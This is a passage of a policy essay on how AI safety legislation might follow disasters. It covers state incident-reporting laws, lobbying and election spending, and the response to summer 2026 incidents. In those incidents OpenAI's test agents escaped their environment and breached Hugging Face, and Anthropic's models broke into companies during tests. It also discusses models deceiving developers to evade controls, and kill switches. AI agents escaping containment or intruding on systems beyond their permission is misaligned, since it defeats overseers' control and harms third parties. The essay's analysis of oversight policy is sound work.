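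If a disaster happened, the matching state laws would be a strong ready-made proposal for Congress. Legislators in several states have voted for them, companies already follow them, and congressional aides could quickly copy the definitions. They have also been through years of what Kingdon calls "softening up." Congress might then pass a law on publishing plans and reporting incidents, with small fines and little new liability. Safety advocates would have a harder time getting anything stricter, because it would go beyond text that most of the interested parties had accepted. But their fallback would be stronger than if the states had done nothing.

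### What companies must report when something goes wrong

The incident-reporting duties are the part of these laws most directly concerned with disasters. In California a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the faster deadlines for urgent cases in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

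| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

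New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same period that Congress chose for cyberattacks in 2022. As with that law, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition excludes most near misses. It covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

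Ortega, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a broader federal rule in *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a programmer without security training break into real systems. If such a programmer then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if nothing was damaged. The agency could investigate and then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

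Ortega borrowed much of this from aviation and nuclear power, where companies also report near misses. But a company could avoid reports by making only modest claims in its case, so someone would have to check that the claims were ambitious enough.

### Lobbying in Washington

The companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign-finance group Issue One compiled the following figures for the second quarter.

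| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, still the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23 percent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups evidently count differently, so comparing one group's figures with the other's would produce a false trend.

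None of these totals measures preparation for a disaster. Meta and Alphabet lobby on many subjects besides AI, and Nvidia has a large interest in which chips it may export. Even lobbying on AI alone covers many issues. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and some of that work concerned matters such as data centres. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

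### Money for the 2026 elections

Much larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million in backing and would support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. By the end of March 2026 its main committee had raised $75.5 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that $75 million of this came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($12.5 million each).

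Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network claimed a much higher total, more than $140 million. Citation Needed, which tracks the spending, attributes less than $6 million to two of the affiliated super PACs. The rest may be pledges, or money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to any super PAC and that co-founder Greg Brockman acts in a personal capacity. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among AI companies and leaders that together gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI's denial covers super PACs, candidates and campaigns but doesn't mention nonprofits.

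Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, and another $20 million in late July. One super PAC tied to the group raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff. At the end of June that super PAC had about $494,000 in hand, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

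The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Groups linked to Anthropic put about $10 million into the race, and Leading the Future attacked Bores, who lost the Democratic primary. The result may discourage other state legislators from sponsoring such bills, although Bores could have lost for many reasons. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story by Earle (2026), a former diplomat says of Anthropic's motive, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

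The state laws only partly fit Stigler's theory. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to keep small companies out, but they could still burden a large rival that had spent less on safety.

Election spending could affect the law passed after a disaster, even if donors never thought about one, because the legislators who vote on that law will already be in office. The studies of gun laws suggested that the party in power largely determines a disaster's effect on the law. A donor who helps elect sympathetic legislators gets some protection against any bill they later vote on.

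### Private briefings and the interview study

Filings and campaign reports leave out much of what companies tell officials. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, Lehane wrote that models were going through government tests even though the federal testing framework was unfinished. Officials can learn through this work what a new model can do before the public does. The public rarely learns what a company said in its discussions with officials, or whether it suggested a law.

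Some briefing happens in public, as when Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites this warning. Such testimony can shape how legislators understand a later disaster, and DeLeo and colleagues' account of ambiguity suggests that shaping their understanding may be as valuable as a draft bill. For example, legislators who already think of AI mainly as a weapon for terrorists may respond to an accident inside an AI company with counterterrorism rules.

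The most careful study of these channels is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

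| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and standards people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding or promoting particular research | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over journalists and coverage | 7 |

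The counts for status and media come from the published abstract by Wei and colleagues. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would leave AI rules too weak, or prevent them altogether. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their rivals have to spend as much. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

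Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the people doing most of the influencing had no chance to describe it. The sample was small and partly a convenience sample. Showing people a list of channels also makes them more likely to name those channels, and the channels experts mention most often may not be the most effective. The interviews are also old for this subject. Only four of the experts mentioned donations, which would seem surprising after the campaign spending of 2026. A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also finds that shaping public narratives is among the most common methods, but counting examples of a method doesn't measure how well it works.

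Wei and colleagues accept that some industry involvement is desirable, and this is the best part of the companies' case. Developers know how their models behave in tests, how much an audit would cost and which safeguards users can get around. Legislators who refused to talk to them would probably write rules that were easy to evade or impossible to follow. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying suggests that busy legislative offices will accept such help from whoever offers it. The risk is depending on companies for facts nobody else can check, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima.

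### Plans written by researchers and advocates

Advocates and researchers have much less money, but many of their plans are explicitly about the aftermath of a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., March 2026) is the most ambitious. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly change this. It wants governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties, including agreed limits on what AI systems may do, in separate modules so that diplomats can use whichever parts suit the crisis.

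Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that governments define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency powers, subject to democratic control. Public AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and give advice, would get a formal role in responding to a crisis and the money to carry it out. The proposals also include back channels between rival governments, like the Cold War hotlines, and technical means of shutting a model down.

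They acknowledge that crises "have not reliably produced good governance", and nuclear history gives reason to doubt the treaties in particular. Governments accepted duties that cost them little after Chernobyl but rejected an expensive one after Fukushima. A treaty module on reporting AI accidents therefore looks more promising than one that limits what the United States and China may build.

Other proposals cover domestic emergency response. Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios: an AI system that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a released model to make biological weapons. In the first, worried employees at an AI company don't know which official to tell. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with developers' staff, and inspectors based inside the companies,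 as at nuclear plants. They also recommend an emergency unit, written plans for particular scenarios, and regular drills. These measures would help officials respond to a disaster. They could also help legislators, who are less likely to pass a law aimed at the wrong cause if they know what happened.

gabsherm argues that the United States has been losing bodies of this kind. The government restructured its AI Safety Institute with a narrower mission, and it dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. That board was one of the closest things the United States had to an accident investigator for computer systems. Without one, the first detailed account of an AI disaster may come from the company responsible.

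The "February 2020" checklist would require much less of governments. Its author wrote it for AI policy groups in early 2026 and named it after the last month before COVID-19 took over American politics. Each group should list its tasks and also ask what it will wish it had done before the crisis. The answer usually includes getting to know officials' staff and the people who work under them. The author admits they have not finished such a plan, and expects most groups to start using theirs too late, because anyone who declares an emergency early risks looking foolish. The advice is sensible and takes few resources to follow, but nobody has tested whether groups with a checklist get better laws.

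Experts were pessimistic about most legal measures even before the recent disputes. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, reports a Delphi study from January and February 2025. Twenty-four American experts judged 11 kinds of measure over several rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI as the least promising. The experts became more sceptical from round to round, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years.

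Events have already contradicted part of this, since OpenAI was endorsing mandatory audits in Illinois little more than a year after the last round. But the experts were right that states would act before Congress. The study also does not show which measures would be feasible after a disaster. Romanosky and colleagues were asking about preventing a catastrophe, and a law passed afterwards would come too late for that. Kingdon's theory implies that a proposal can go from hopeless to likely within weeks, so advocates have some reason to keep drafts that experts consider impossible.

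### The wake-up call that may not come

Many of these plans assume that a disaster will make people take AI risks seriously. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that a disaster with this effect may not happen. If safeguards stop amateurs but fail against determined attackers, there may be no small disasters before a very large one. Near misses rarely make front-page news, and job losses may build up too slowly to cause sudden alarm.

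People may also fail to notice AI's part in a disaster. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of a skilled gang, and investigators may need years to trace an engineered disease. By then, legislators may have passed a law that doesn't address AI, such as one on hospital firewalls, and turned to other issues. Even if everyone blames AI, the disaster may not concern the issues that AI safety groups work on. A fake video that caused a market panic would lead to rules on fake videos, and after mass redundancies legislators would consult unions and employers instead of AI safety groups. Leicht thinks the first big shock will settle most legislators' positions, so later ones will matter less.

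These doubts can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance of a large AI disaster within five years, a 50 percent chance that people identify AI's role in time, and a one-in-three chance that the disaster concerns the issue a group has prepared for. The group's draft would then have a 10 percent chance of being relevant. Leicht's remedies could improve those odds. If quicker investigation raised the second figure to 75 percent, and an alliance with unions and other campaigners doubled the third, the chance would be 30 percent.

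Supporters of preparation can accept most of this. A checklist takes a few days of staff time, so a 10 percent chance of using it may be enough to justify the work. Leicht's objection is stronger against a group that rejects a modest law now because it expects a better one after a disaster. Incident reporting could also reduce the delay in identifying AI's role, if the law covers near misses.

Two earlier laws give some reason to question Leicht's view that only the first shock counts. The cyber reporting law passed only after SolarWinds, a pipeline attack and a war. The aviation Act of 1958 followed two collisions that came almost two years after the one over the Grand Canyon. In both cases the first shock led to proposals, and later shocks helped them pass. But legislators already broadly agreed on both subjects, and opinions on AI could harden faster.

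### Preparation for a disaster, or for the next vote

Most of the companies' activity looks like ordinary lobbying. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to a count cited by POGO, which is more than enough to explain the growth in spending. The founders of Leading the Future said they wanted to win seats in the 2026 midterms. Lehane defends reverse federalism as a way to avoid conflicting state rules. OpenAI comes closer to planning for a disaster in its June agenda, where it suggests that policymakers start considering "model containment playbooks" and incident reporting, but it lists these as ideas for the future.

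In 2024, Anthropic argued that governments should act before an AI disaster happens. Its argument is the clearest case of a company thinking publicly about the law that would follow one. Chatham House, gabsherm and the checklist's author, by contrast, say they are preparing for the aftermath. So the people who talk most about the aftermath are mostly those with the least money and the fewest lobbyists.

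However, public statements are poor evidence of private plans. A company would gain little by announcing that it had a bill ready for the week after a catastrophe, and disclosure forms don't require it to. Nobody has published memos and drafts from an AI company like those that exposed Boeing's influence on the 2018 certification law. Without such documents, an outsider can't tell a company that supports SB 53 because it expects a disaster from one that only wants the same rules in every state.

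The distinction may matter more for judging motives than for the eventual law. Like the oil-spill bills that predated the Exxon Valdez, the state AI laws could be useful after a disaster, whatever their sponsors expected. The trust that lobbyists have built with committee staff while working on other bills could also be useful. Companies are probably better prepared than their public statements suggest, since much of what they do for the next vote would also help them after a disaster. A treaty module or a checklist has fewer uses if no disaster occurs.

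## What lawmakers and companies did after the AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was serious, but nobody died. Hugging Face said the agents had reached some internal data and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The incident is the closest thing so far to a real test of advance engagement on AI, because legislators already had drafts, companies had proposals and advocates had organised.

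The breach only partly fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event. It was sudden, but there was little for television to film, and the facts came out in stages. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, saying it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. The roundup also reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three companies during tests. More disclosures followed into October, so legislators were responding to a series of incidents.

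After the breach, some legislators wanted a way to shut models down, and watchdog groups asked Congress to investigate. Nvidia and its partners argued that defenders need AI models anyone can download, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese model of that kind to contain the intrusion.

### Two House bills on 23 July

Members of Congress introduced four bills on the security of advanced AI between 21 and 23 July. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, which he almost certainly did not write in response. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with several House members, proposed letting companies share information about AI threats. The other two bills, both in the House, got more attention.

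Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its posted text is stamped 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the breach. The bill would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order.

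*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach. The supporters it lists are advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, and none are AI companies. One supporter praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

The bill might not have covered the breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a structured test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. One amendment would close this gap, which looks like a small example of Romano's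 complaint that legislators in a crisis use text written for some other problem.

The other House bill, the FRONTIER Act, had a longer history. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was moved by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In early June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

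On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of that draft covering the most advanced models. The best account of their changes is *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post by Canary, a group that was preparing comments for the sponsors. The table draws on that post, Roll Call's report on the June draft, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | June draft | July bill |
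|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Smallest developers covered | Those with over $50 million in revenue | Any that train a large enough model |
| A model deceiving its developer counts as an incident | No | Yes, outside tests designed to provoke it |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | No | Yes, for the commerce secretary |
| State laws displaced | Those on AI development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports |
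| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach. Unlike California's law, it counts any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Canary interprets loss of control to include a model breaking out of a test.

The breach probably didn't prompt most of these changes, although one cosponsor, Erin Houchin, cited it when the bill came out. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) has 21 July in its file name, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July. The sponsors must have done most of the rewriting before OpenAI's admission. They could have shortened the reporting deadline in an afternoon, but an emergency power with hearings, time limits and criminal penalties takes longer to write.

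The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's SB 53, which predates the June draft. Under the bill, it is a risk that could contribute to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July revision added the "single incident" condition, which the June draft had left out, bringing the federal text closer to the state law.

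The new coverage of developers with no revenue shows how easily people can overestimate their influence. Canary's author had publicly criticised the omission of these developers two days before writing about the new bill, and was pleased to find them included. But the sponsors had probably finished the text before the criticism appeared. Someone else may have raised the point earlier, or the drafters may have noticed it themselves. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) does quote Scott Peters, another cosponsor, crediting "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the June draft.

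### September: a resignation, a statement and two California laws

Congress did little in August, although Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview that further hacks made it urgent to pass the kill switch bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the post spread widely, and public debate moved from computer security towards losing control of AI altogether.

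On 9 September OpenAI used Kingdon's metaphor in the title of a statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning, and said it would accept a law that wasn't "exactly what we would have designed". Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and to require them to warn any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. That requirement would have covered Hugging Face, though Lehane doesn't name it. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices, which Lehane doesn't mention.

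In the same statement, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to back. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in what AI models can do. Two of the bills directly concern oversight of advanced AI. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence.

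Both bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support came too late to win any votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them the same day, and the support probably made little difference to him. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the breach, but the breach may have made them harder to vote against or veto.

In an essay a few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised outside evaluators a place inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the commitment that day. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but didn't promise anything similar. Four customers soon sued, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law.

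### The Senate talks

The most promising federal bill was one that nobody outside the negotiations had seen. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on it with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the terms that aides and a lobbyist had described to Reuters:

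- AI developers would have a "duty of care", meaning a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.
- The federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators hadn't settled who would test the models or how much power the government would have. One version would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Cruz stressed biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Neither emphasis quite matched the problem that the Hugging Face breach had exposed.

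Prospects for a bipartisan AI safety bill faded within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. On 16 September, one week after Lehane declared the policy window open, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

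On the same day, a group of advocacy organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and a guarantee that states could still set stricter rules. The signatories include AI safety groups such as Encode AI, along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Leicht had advised AI safety groups to build alliances this broad. But the demand to preserve state powers conflicted with one of the main terms of the Senate talks, so the groups with the most interest in a federal law were also helping to make that particular deal harder to reach.

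Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry and held a hearing, but neither advanced the bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, adding, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Other senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but Republicans blocked both. The Senate's usual fast-track procedure requires unanimous consent, so it was unlikely to work for disputed bills.

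### A voluntary accord instead of a law

On 29 September President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings.

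Some of these promises resemble the duties in the FRONTIER Act, but no court could enforce them. The accord also had no regulator behind it, whereas the nuclear industry's own inspectors could rely on one with the power to shut a plant down. Still, the accord may have had more force than its critics allowed. By early December the White House's new task force on AI had given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors.

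Other officials used powers they already had. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The executive branch and the courts could act while Congress was still negotiating, as they could after the accidents at Three Mile Island and on the Deepwater Horizon.

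### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Company drafts rarely become public while a law is still under discussion. This one would have required evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to assess advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer, and to threaten to cause $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

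The FRONTIER Act uses similar thresholds, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model without going to court first. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the company would revise the language overriding state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

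The public learned of Boeing's influence on the 2018 certification law only after the law had passed and two aircraft had crashed. Anthropic's critics saw its draft in time to make the company partly back down. A private draft is riskier when the public and the press are already watching, roughly as Culpepper would predict.

### The election and the polls

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. To pass a law, they will usually need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which leaves them 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House.

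Lawmakers also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A similar jurisdictional dispute between two agencies held up the drug bill in 1936. In November, a scandal at Nvidia over chips that may have reached China also took up much of Congress's attention and led to a push for stricter export controls. A technology can have several policy windows open at once, and they compete for the same committee time.

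Polls suggest that voters want AI rules, but they are less specific than advocates sometimes imply:

- **Shutdown powers.** Lieu and Moran cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. People readily agree to a safeguard when a question mentions no cost.
- **The midterm vote.** In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*. The question combined the two subjects.
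- **Data centres.** A CBS exit poll found substantial majorities against having a data centre built in their own community, and these voters leaned towards Democrats. Many were presumably thinking of electricity bills and water.
- **A slowdown.** A poll published in December by Transformer, a publication about AI, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

The exit polls probably measure anger about data centres at least as much as fear of rogue agents. Legislators could respond to that anger with a law on water and electricity use, as California did in September.

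### Three bills by early December

By 4 December there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
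| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get approval before release | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal standards |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |
| First public version | Early December | Early December | June |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face breach. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve, and would in effect ban AI research with no meaningful human involvement. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, more than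 two years after the breach.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act overrode three functions of state law and had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte. The revised version, from December, leaves stronger state laws alone and has none of those Republicans as formal sponsors, although Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking. Trahan seems to have gained support from the other side by giving up the override that had attracted Republicans.

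All three bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. Like the oil-spill bills of 1989, they will then be ready-made proposals that lawmakers can use after another incident.

### Whether the companies meant it

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed position during these months. One possible explanation is that their own models' behavior alarmed them. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have done much less. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators also went beyond what any law required.

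The companies may instead have been trying to set the terms of a law they now expected. Much of what Lehane asked for in September was already in a federal blueprint that OpenAI had published before the breach, though the breach gave the company a new reason to hurry. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had criticised that blueprint because its most important requirements, including the risk evaluations and audits, relied on methods that didn't exist yet. A law based on it might require little of companies for some time. OpenAI's concern also looks recent, because according to a New York Times report of 29 September, executives had put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings that the company supervised its model tests poorly.

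Anthropic's conduct can also be read both ways. Its proposal to override SB 53 looks like a reversal, but in 2025 the company had opposed removing state laws without a federal replacement, and its draft included one. Many supporters of SB 53 objected that the replacement looked weaker.

These motives can easily coexist, since a company that is worried about its models may still prefer the rules that suit it. Its response to the SAFE AI Act would be better evidence of its motives than any of its statements so far, because limits on the pace of development would hurt the leading companies more than audits would.

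### How the episode bears on the first three claims

**Disasters make new law more likely.** By 4 December, 141 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the breach and later incidents had been followed by many bills, a hearing and an accord, but no federal law on the safety of advanced AI. The Oil Pollution Act took far longer, so it's too early to count this as a failure. The incidents were also far less harmful than a plane crash, and a weak response to a breach is little evidence of how Congress would respond to a disaster that killed people.

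It is hard to say how much of the activity the breach caused. Mythos had already persuaded Trahan, and Lieu's text was finished before the breach became known, so both bills would probably have appeared in July or soon afterwards without it. Coxon resigned just before the busiest two weeks of September, and the advocates' letter cites whistleblowers as well as the summer's incidents. Rep. George Whitesides's office describes another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees.

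Preemption of state laws was in the June draft, the July bill, the Senate talks and Anthropic's October text, so the summer's incidents hadn't removed it. By early December, after Democrats had won Congress, none of the three leading bills would preempt state laws stronger than their own provisions. The election is the most likely explanation for this change. The studies of gun laws similarly found that a disaster's effect depended on which party held power.

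**The law that passes is mostly text prepared earlier.** California's two laws fit this claim, since both bills were more than a year old. At the federal level there are only bills to judge, and whether they fit depends on when they were introduced. Bills introduced within a week of OpenAI's admission used text written beforehand, some of it close to state law. By December legislators had had time to write new provisions, such as limits on the pace of development, which were stricter than almost anything in the earlier drafts. Old text had its greatest advantage in the first few weeks, but Congress passed nothing then.

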